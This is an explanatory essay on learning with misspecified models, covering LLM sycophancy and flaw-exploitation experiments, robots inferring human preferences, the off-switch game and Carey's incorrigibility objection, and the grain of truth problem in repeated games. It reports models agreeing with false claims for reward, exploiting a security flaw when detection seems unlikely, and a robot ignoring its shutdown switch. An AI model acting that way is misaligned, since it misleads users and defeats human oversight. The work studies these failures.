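In one account of sycophancy, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and each action earns a reward with a fixed probability. Under each of the agent's hypotheses, agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ, and only the value of θ varies between hypotheses. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, the agent can't represent a user who usually rewards both actions.

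Suppose agreeing actually earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting 90%. An agent that starts by agreeing concludes that θ is 0.6, infers that correcting would earn a reward only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that starts by correcting concludes that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. If the true figures are 20% and 40%, each action makes the other look better, and the agent alternates forever. Correcting is the only lasting outcome if it earns a reward more than half the time and agreeing does so less than half the time. An agent with a correct model would settle on correcting whenever it earned a reward more often than agreeing.

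To test this, Xu and colleagues gave six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families a series of false claims, such as that the earth is flat. They prompted each model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" by agreeing with each claim or correcting it, and to check the history for what earned rewards. They varied the two reward probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid and ran ten trials of 50 steps at each grid point, showing the model its last ten results.

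The results resembled the theory's predictions. The models mostly corrected the user when only correcting was well rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreeing was. Behavior varied widely when both were well rewarded, and the models switched actions most often when both were poorly rewarded.

Xu and colleagues compare these results with those of an agent that already knows both reward probabilities, not one that has a correctly specified model but still has to learn. Suppose an agent estimates the two probabilities separately, starts both at 50%, always takes the action that looks better and remembers only ten results. It will tend to stick with the first action it tries if both are usually rewarded, but will keep switching if both are rarely rewarded. So the same pattern could come from a short memory and too little exploration, without any misspecification.

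A different experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the history contains 80 cases of agreeing, 64 of them rewarded, and 20 cases of correcting, 18 of them rewarded. An agent that estimates the two probabilities separately gets 80% for agreeing and 90% for correcting, so it corrects the user. An agent that estimates only θ counts the 64 rewarded agreements and the 2 unrewarded corrections as evidence for agreeing. Its estimate of θ is 66 out of 100, or 0.66, so it agrees. Researchers could also ask the model for both probabilities and check whether they always add up to 100%.

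The deception experiment is a game in which an agent can report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting the flaw earns 100 points if the system doesn't detect it and loses 100 if it does, so exploiting is better than reporting only if the chance of detection is below 45%. In the theory, the agent considers only a limited range of values for this chance. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent exploits the flaw forever, however often the system detects it. If the whole range is above 45%, the agent always reports the flaw.

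Xu and colleagues set these ranges with prompts. They told one version of each model that it was optimistic, believed the risk was below 10% and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told a second version that it was pessimistic, believed the risk was above 90% and made safety its highest priority. They told a third to estimate the risk from the results but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. In all six language models, the optimistic version exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic version almost never did, even when there was no risk. The third exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once the risk passed 45%.

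This shows that the models follow such prompts, but it is weak evidence about what they can believe. A model may keep an accurate estimate of the risk while playing its assigned role, just as an actor can play a reckless gambler while knowing the odds. A direct check would be to show the model the same history without the role and ask how often the system detected the exploit. If the answer is right, the model's hypothesis class already included the correct risk. The pessimistic prompt has a further problem, since it changes the agent's goal as well as its beliefs.

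Prompting experiments can still show how a model would behave if it held a given belief. To show that it actually holds a misspecified belief, researchers would need to find an error that persists across different prompts and despite plentiful evidence, and that predicts the model's choices in new situations. The sycophancy experiment comes closer to showing this because its prompt doesn't supply the belief.

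Xu and colleagues propose using misspecification by building agents that cannot represent a low risk of detection. In their model, this prevents deception. But the agent also can't learn that a risk is low when it is, so designers would have to choose carefully which risks to treat this way.

### Checking the whole list

Many statisticians would reply that nobody should rely on Bayes' rule alone to learn. The statistician George Box famously said that "all models are wrong", yet Bayesian statisticians do useful work. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, attribute much of this success to checking and revising models, which they place outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. A statistician fits a model with Bayes' rule, looks for ways the data contradict it, and then changes it. Gelman and Shalizi complain that some theorists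 have discouraged such checks because the checks don't fit the theory.

Checking a hypothesis directly against the data can expose an error that the posterior hides. Suppose the program with hypotheses of 25% and 75% has seen 55 heads in 100 flips. Its odds for 75% are 59,000 to 1, but only because 25% fits the data even worse. A check would show that 75% also fits badly, because a coin that lands heads 75% of the time would give 55 heads or fewer in only about one of every 90,000 sets of 100 flips.

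More data also makes it easier to detect a false model, even where it can't improve the posterior. In the example with 30% and 60%, 50 heads in 100 flips is two standard deviations below what the 60% hypothesis predicts, which is only suspicious. After 400 flips, 200 heads is four standard deviations below. In the regression experiment, a simple plot would show half the points at exactly (0, 0), which a model with the same noise level everywhere can't explain.

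Whether the monopolist discovers that its model is false depends on what it checks. True revenue in equilibrium averages 35/36 × 68 + 1/36 × 20, or 66.7. The false model predicts exactly this average, because fitting b makes predicted and actual revenue agree, so a monopolist who checked only total revenue would never find anything wrong. Comparing sales at each price would reveal the error quickly, since the model predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price and the true average is 2.

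Someone has to think of a suitable check, and a failed check doesn't identify a replacement for the model. Gelman's approach gives no complete rule for either step, and according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that the approach is underdeveloped. Jewson describes a related method, sensitivity analysis, in which the statistician repeats the analysis with slightly different models to see whether the conclusions change. This also depends on which alternatives the statistician thinks of. Starting with a more flexible model reduces the problem, but Jewson warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

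An automated agent could run many standard checks by itself, such as whether events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, but it can only check predictions about things it observes. In Xu and colleagues' game, an agent that always reports the security flaw collects no data on the chance of detection, so it could not tell from its records whether its range of possible risks was right.

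## Robots that infer human preferences from a fixed list of features

A robot that must learn what a person wants needs a model of that person, and this model can be false in the same way as the earlier models of coins, curves and prices.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table, and its owner wants it to take a different path. Writing down exactly what the owner wants is hard, so researchers have the robot infer it from the owner's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The designer lists features of the arm's path, such as its distance from the table and from a laptop, and each way of weighting them is a hypothesis about what the owner wants. The robot then updates the probability of each hypothesis using demonstrations, in which the owner guides the arm through the whole task, or corrections, in which the owner pushes the arm while it is moving.

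### A formula for noisy choices

To use Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of the owner's choice under each hypothesis. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they tend to choose better options but sometimes don't. If a weighting θ gives the path x a cost C(x), then

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × C(x)) / the sum of exp(−β × C(y)) over every path y the person could have chosen

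The parameter β sets how closely the robot expects a person's choices to follow the costs. If two paths have costs of 1 and 2, the robot expects the person to take the lower-cost path 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5.

Designers usually fix β in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead has the robot estimate β together with the weights and treats β as a measure of confidence. If a person's choice looks bad under every weighting on the list, the best explanation is a low β. For example, suppose the person takes a path whose cost is 2 higher than that of the only alternative under every weighting. The probability of this choice is about 0.25% if β is 3 and 50% if β is 0, so a single such choice shifts the odds toward β = 0 by a factor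 of about 200.

A β of zero therefore works as a catch-all hypothesis. Unlike "something else", it gives every path a definite probability, so the robot can apply Bayes' rule to it. It misdescribes the owner, who may have a good reason for the choice. But the mistake is fairly safe, because a random choice is equally probable under every weighting, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

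### Correcting a robot for something it can't represent

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of three features covered the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right weighting with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not on the list, the robot spread its probability over all the weightings and settled on the lowest values of β.

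This signal can fail in both directions. When people started from a different position, some paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and from such a path the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In another test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature that was on the list. They lowered the cup gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula goes straight down to the table and stays there. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, although all 12 together led it to the right answer.

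Varied demonstrations make a missing feature easier to detect, because a wrong hypothesis is unlikely to fit all of them. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a longer or more flexible list of features makes detection harder, since some wrong hypothesis will usually fit any single demonstration. A designer also can't tell from a low β whether the list is incomplete or the formula for human choices is wrong.

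Corrections are riskier than demonstrations because the robot acts on them at once. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also moves the cup closer to the table, so a standard robot concludes that this is what she wants.

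The robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. Suppose the person pushes mostly sideways with a force of 5, when a downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much. The squares differ by 24. If she had pushed almost straight down with a force of 1.2, the squares would have differed by 0.44, and the estimate would have been about 55 times as high. The robot changes its weights less when its estimate of β is lower.

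The researchers compared this robot with one that kept β fixed. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list. The robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the desired behavior in those tasks (p = 0.001), and the two robots did about equally well in the rest (p = 0.9991).

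Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the robot still had no way to learn the right preference, even though it had stopped learning the wrong one. The study was small, and the researchers told participants what to correct, so it does not show how well the method handles people's own preferences.

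### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects a gap in its list can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β prompts the robot to ask for "feature traces". To teach the robot about the laptop, for example, a person places its arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person repeats this from several heights and in several directions.

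A small neural network then learns a function whose value falls along each trace. This takes little human effort because every pair of points on a trace is a training example. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 pairs. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it couldn't explain, and updates the weights. It can score the new hypothesis only because it kept the old evidence, as the food inspector kept her five test results.

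The researchers compared this with a neural network that learned the whole reward function from demonstrations. Across three tasks, the robot that learned from traces came closer to the true preferences, whatever the amount of data. Twelve volunteers then taught three features each, using ten traces per feature. They worked in simulation because of the pandemic. Their features were much closer in quality to those of experts than to random ones. However, all the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and they also knew in advance which feature to teach.

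The method can add features to the robot's list, but it builds them from a fixed set of measurements. The network received the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, or the orientation of the robot's hand. A person could teach this robot to avoid a laptop but not to be more careful when the coffee is hot, because nothing in its data varies with temperature. Bobu and colleagues add that some preferences, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to demonstrate.

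*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to demonstrations. People teach the robot each feature separately and then show it how to combine them, so they have to know beforehand which features matter.

### Wrong assumptions about a person's options

A robot can infer the wrong preference even when the person's true preference is on its list. The formula for noisy choices compares the person's choice with the other options they had, and the robot may be wrong about what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts.

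Suppose a shopper keeps buying a flashy packet instead of one that is better value, because she has noticed only the flashy one. A robot watching her starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that she likes flashy packaging and that she wants value for money. It assumes that she saw both packets and picks the one she prefers 90% of the time. After one purchase, it is 90% sure that she likes flashy packaging. After ten, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1. If the robot knew that she had noticed only the flashy packet, the odds would stay even, because she would have bought that packet whichever she preferred. As in Berk's theorem, more data makes the robot nearly certain of a false hypothesis, since each of its hypotheses combines a preference with the same false assumption about what she saw.

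Freedman and colleagues used simulated people and robots on small grids containing lava to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They measured how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot often chose an equally good path anyway. The average loss was by far the highest when the best option was one that only the robot considered, and the person also had options that the robot left out. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for someone with their preferences, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

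Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If assuming the larger set when the smaller one is correct makes the robot do worse, then assuming the smaller set when the larger one is correct makes it do better by the same amount. The expected loss is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. But a particular robot will usually make the same mistake every time, so its designer can't rely on the errors cancelling out.

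The robot may also be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that this error is harmless if the robot acts on the single weighting that best fits a noisily rational person's orders. A wrong noise level multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, so the same action still comes out best. The error can change what a robot does if it also takes its prior into account. Skalse and Abate study wrong models of human behavior more broadly in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

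### The off-switch game

Errors in a robot's list of features matter most when a person wants to stop the robot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot has a reason to let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want. In their game, a robot considers an action without knowing how valuable it is to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

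Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +3 and presses the switch when it is worth −1, for an average of 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

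When people can make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the risk of human error. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error. In all these versions, the choice depends on what the robot believes about the action, even if those beliefs are false.

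### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails if the robot's prior or its list of possible rewards contains an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but such a mistake can remove the robot's reason to respect it.

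Suppose the robot considers only two possible values for an action, +1 and +2, and treats them as equally likely, but the true value is −10. The human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 1.5 and that deferring to the human is worth 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, because it expects the human to block a good action 10% of the time. So it ignores the switch and causes a loss of 10. If it had deferred, the human would have stopped it 90% of the time, and the average loss would have been 1.

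The robot would learn nothing from watching the human press the switch. The probability of a press is 10% whether the action is worth +1 or +2, so both hypotheses stay at 50%, and the robot treats every press as a human error. Under its model, three presses in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000, yet its estimate of the action's value would still be 1.5. As in the card game, counting the presses would reveal the problem.

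Carey gives the example of a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In the worst case, the system expects to gain 54 from an action that loses 50, and it continues regardless of what the human orders. Programming the system to obey its shutdown switch works only until the system finds a route that avoids the places where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because the system then shuts itself down even when it is working properly.

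### Replies to Carey

One response is to expand the list. In the example above, the robot would defer if it gave the value of −10 a probability of just 1.7%. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include a feature when they are unsure whether it matters.

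But designers can only include what they think of. Carey argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is infeasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Even a complete list of features may not be enough for the robot to identify the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what the robot can learn from an action that is optimal for two goals. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, and the person takes an action that is the only optimal one for the true goal but one of two optimal ones for the other. A perfectly rational person would take that action with probability 1 if they had the true goal and 1/2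 if they had the other, so the robot's confidence in the true goal rises only to two-thirds.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each ordered action could have been the best one under some weighting of its features. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the test improved the results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

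Carey replies with a case that the test would miss. Suppose the robot's software represents two different actions as the same action, and a person always chooses the better one. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. The error is in the robot's ontology, and no one can detect it from the robot's own records because they don't distinguish the two actions.

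Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has some incentive to keep the module and none to avoid it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the same theory but does not construct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. The theorem is a good reason to build uncertainty into a robot, but it does not justify leaving out a switch that works when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

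### Features and goals from language models

Language models can now help fill gaps in the list of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people correct a robot in words as well as by demonstration. The words determine which features the robot considers, and the demonstrations determine their weights. This division is sensible because "keep it away from the laptop" names the relevant feature, whereas after a push the robot has to guess which feature the person meant.

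*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that people demonstrate poorly. If people care about a feature and demonstrate it well, it varies little across demonstrations. When a feature varies widely, the robot tells people it is uncertain about that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. These requests worked significantly better than random ones. But the robot can measure this variation only for features it already computes.

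*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar signals to decide which questions to ask people. Its features can come from a designer, from training or from a language model given a description of the task, but the method assumes a set of candidate features is available. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model picks out the parts of the robot's data relevant to an instruction. The simulated people in its tests have preferences about five features chosen in advance, so the tests can't show how the method handles a preference about any other feature.

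*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed list with a set of possible goals that a language model maintains in plain language. The model gives each goal a probability and revises both the goals and the probabilities during a conversation. In three text-based settings, this method matched people's preferences better than methods that relied on the conversation alone. Its hypothesis class includes any goal the language model might propose, which is far more than a designer could write down, but the class is harder to inspect for gaps.

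People still have to notice that something is wrong and say so. For a robot, someone must also connect the words to its measurements. A language model can easily suggest "be careful with fragile things", but the robot must then work out which objects it detects are fragile. This is a form of ontology identification, the problem of finding in an agent's model the things its goal was meant to refer to.

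The system also needs a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant that starts out uncertain about the user's goal, and people rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. Training it requires a model that predicts how a person will respond to its actions. If such a model assumes that the shopper saw both packets of peanuts, the system will still conclude that she likes flashy packaging, no matter how many goals a language model can propose.

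## Players who must predict each other: the grain of truth problem

The robots in the last section had to learn what people wanted, which didn't depend on what the robots believed. Two learners who must predict each other have a harder problem, because each one's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. A designer who lists the strategies an opponent might use therefore has to include those the opponent would choose based on its own list.

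Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly and see each other's past moves. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. Each player's hypothesis class is a set of strategies that the other might be using, and the player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. If both players choose best replies to their beliefs, the class has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

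### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A solution would help explain how players can learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who know their own payoffs, choose the best strategy given their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually chose, the players come to predict each other accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

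"Compatible" here means what mathematicians call absolute continuity. Each player's beliefs must give a positive probability to every set of possible courses of play that has a positive probability under the real strategies. A grain of truth guarantees this, but the condition is slightly weaker. Suppose a player is certain that the other will flip a fair coin to choose the first move and then cooperate forever, but the other uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The true strategy isn't on the player's list, but the condition holds because the player gave a positive probability to everything that can happen.

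The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only about what the players actually do. Nachbar's survey article *Belief Learning* points out that a player can stay wrong forever about how the other would respond to a move that is never made. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the course of play still matches that of some equilibrium.

### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A point in the next round is worth 90% of a point now.

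The class contains only "grim trigger" strategies. Each one cooperates until a preset round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One has no preset round, so it never defects first.

Suppose that in round 9 a player thinks the other will either start defecting in round 10 or never defect first. Defecting now is worth 14 points in total, 5 at once and 9 from mutual defection afterwards. Cooperating until the other defects is worth 30 if the other never does and 11.1 if the other defects in round 10. The player should therefore defect in round 9 if it is more than about 85% sure that the other will defect in round 10, and otherwise keep cooperating. Both plans are grim triggers, so the best reply is in the class. The class contains a best reply for any prior over it, because after one defection every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best reply is then to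 defect too. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is enough to break this class. Under the payoffs above, suppose that in round 9 a player gives a 90% probability to a grim trigger that will defect in round 10, and 10% to tit-for-tat. The player should defect in round 9, as before. But in round 10 it should cooperate once as a test, and return to lasting cooperation if the other cooperates in round 11. The test loses 1 point against a grim trigger and gains about 16.4 against tit-for-tat, even if the player cautiously defects in round 11 while waiting to see the other's response. It is worthwhile because the average gain is 0.1 × 16.4 − 0.9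 × 1, or about 0.7 points. A player who defects, tests and then returns to cooperation is using neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so its opponent has no hypothesis for it.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this happens in many games, for any reasonably varied class the players start with. The clearest case is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the pennies match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds in every round.

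Suppose each player considers three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round. Each player would learn to predict an opponent who used any of these. But the best reply is to adapt to what the other player does, and none of the three strategies does that.

Nachbar describes what can happen if both players show heads in round 1. Both players now think heads more likely, so Player 1 keeps showing heads while Player 2 switches to tails for good. After round 2, Player 1 has seen one head and one tail, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so Player 1 can keep showing heads and losing forever. A fair coin has about a 1 in a million chance of landing tails 20 times in a row, yet after 20 tails Player 1 is still certain that Player 2 is choosing like a fair coin.

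Nachbar's argument shows that a longer list doesn't solve the problem. Player 2 can beat any deterministic strategy for Player 1 in every round by working out Player 1's next move and showing the other side. A program that does this needs only a few more lines of code than Player 1's own, so any list that isn't oddly selective will include it. Nachbar calls this program the "evil twin" of Player 1's strategy in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a later paper on the same problem.

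If Player 1 can learn to predict every strategy on the list, it would learn to predict the evil twin too. It would then see that it was going to lose every round and want to change its strategy. So the original strategy can't be a best reply for a player who considers the evil twin possible.

Player 1 can't avoid this problem by randomizing. If a random strategy is a best reply, then so is every deterministic strategy it might follow. Nachbar assumes that if the random strategy is on the list, at least one of these simpler deterministic strategies is too, but the argument above has already ruled out a deterministic best reply on the list. Adding more complicated strategies to the list doesn't help either, because the best reply then becomes even more complicated. For example, if each player believes that the other remembers at most the last k rounds, the best reply has to remember more than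 k.

The players also cannot consider every possible strategy. For any method a player uses to forecast the next move, some possible opponent shows heads whenever the forecast gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

The published version of the later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005), concludes that in many games no class of strategies can have all three of these properties: the players can learn to predict any strategy in it, it is sufficiently varied, and it contains their best replies. The result also covers players who randomize and choose replies that are close enough to the best.

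Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the better move in any single round, whatever the other player does. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy on the list, and finds that this is possible in many games the theorem covers, including coordination games.

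*Belief Learning* adds that players can sometimes reach an equilibrium with lists that leave out their best replies. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other flips a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so each is in effect certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent. In matching pennies, each comes to believe that the other's coin is fair, and both do show heads about half the time. But typically neither is randomizing, and an outsider could often spot the pattern in their moves.

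### When each player's payoffs are private

Nachbar's theorem concerns the players' initial beliefs, or priors. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about priors, or even that the players use Bayes' rule. They assume instead that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning.

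In this version of matching pennies, the players compete for treats, and each knows only its own tastes. If both show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips.

Suppose buying a cone is worth −2 to B, buying a shake −3, eating chips +1 and drinking coke +1.5. B gets the chips by showing heads when A shows tails, and the coke by showing tails when A shows heads. If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, then showing heads is worth 1 − 3p to B, and showing tails is worth 4.5p − 3. The two are equal only when p is exactly 8/15, or about 53.3%. B shows heads for certain if its prediction is 53%, and tails for certain if it is 54%.

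B's prediction depends on a finite record of past moves, so it can take only finitely many values in any round. But B's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that one of those predictions leaves B exactly indifferent between heads and tails is zero. The same is true of A, so neither player randomizes in any round.

At least one of them must then be predicting badly. If A expects B to show tails, A shows tails to match. If B correctly expects this, B shows heads to avoid a match, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same happens if A expects heads, so the two players cannot each make the best reply to a correct prediction.

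This version of the argument assumes players care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove the result for players who also plan ahead, in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs of such a game, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

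The proof depends on players acting on any difference in value, however small. A player who treated 53% and 54% as equally good could randomize, and the argument would no longer apply. An outside observer may also not notice the failure, because the players' moves can still have the same overall frequencies as in equilibrium.

### Reflective oracles

Suppose each of two players is a program that can read the other's code. If each runs the other to predict its move and pick the best reply, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes.

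A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that cuts this regress short. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and Leike and colleagues used it to attack the grain of truth problem. Programs can flip coins, and at any point they can ask the oracle a question of this form: does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p? The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
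- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, or at random.

Program T may query the oracle, so some of the oracle's answers are about programs whose output depends on those answers. This seems to allow a paradox. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle rates less likely.

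If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is false. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is again false. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time. That is less than 50%, so the rules require the oracle to answer no every time. The only remaining possibility is that the oracle answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the rules allow a random answer.

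This is matching pennies between a program and the oracle, and the solution is again to randomize. Answering at random also lets the oracle avoid revealing that the probability is exactly 50%, which the program could use to contradict it.

A player can use the oracle to find a best reply. Say it can choose between two moves whose expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are V(a) and V(b). It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

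½ × (V(a) − V(b) + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. If a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers yes, and the player chooses a. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and any answer gives a best reply. So when an equilibrium requires players to randomize in exact proportions, the oracle can supply the proportions.

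### A class that contains its own best replies

The class that solves the problem consists of every strategy a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies, which are those a program can carry out without the oracle.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why the class has a grain of truth. A player starts with a prior that gives some weight to every program. Some programs never finish and so never choose a move, but the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute the player's overall prediction of what the other will do, and the best reply to that prediction. This makes the best reply a strategy in the class, so the other player's prior gives it positive weight.

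This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because one of his assumptions fails. He assumed that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains some deterministic strategy that it might turn out to follow. Wyeth and colleagues construct a random strategy for which this is false. In round t, it queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on that list. If one is program number 500, the random strategy is certain to differ from it in round 500.

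Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because a program must be able to compute the payoffs, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to them. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that two moves are exactly equal in value. This answer is less satisfying than the one to Nachbar because it depends partly on restricting the payoffs, and people's preferences may not be computable.

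Leike and colleagues presented their 2016 paper as a full solution, but they concentrated on players who don't know what game they are playing, and suggested without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met too. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, it neither correctly stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their new paper provides one, so there are now two convergence results.

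One result applies to players who repeat a game they know and always choose the best reply to their beliefs. With probability 1, their play from some point on closely resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads and tails with nearly even odds, even though Bayes' rule does not require them to randomize.

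The other result is for players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. A player that always makes its best reply may never try an unfamiliar move it thinks might do permanent damage, and so never learn whether the move is harmful. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. A hypothesis with a probability of 5% guides about one stretch of play in 20, which gives the player a chance to test it. If all the players do this, the probability that any given one is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1.

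### What "limit-computable" means for a builder

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that some program can produce a series of answers that get closer to the correct one, without ever showing how close they are.

A simpler case shows how weak this is. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program will ever stop. They run it, write down "no", and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end. But while it is "no", nobody watching can tell whether it is final.

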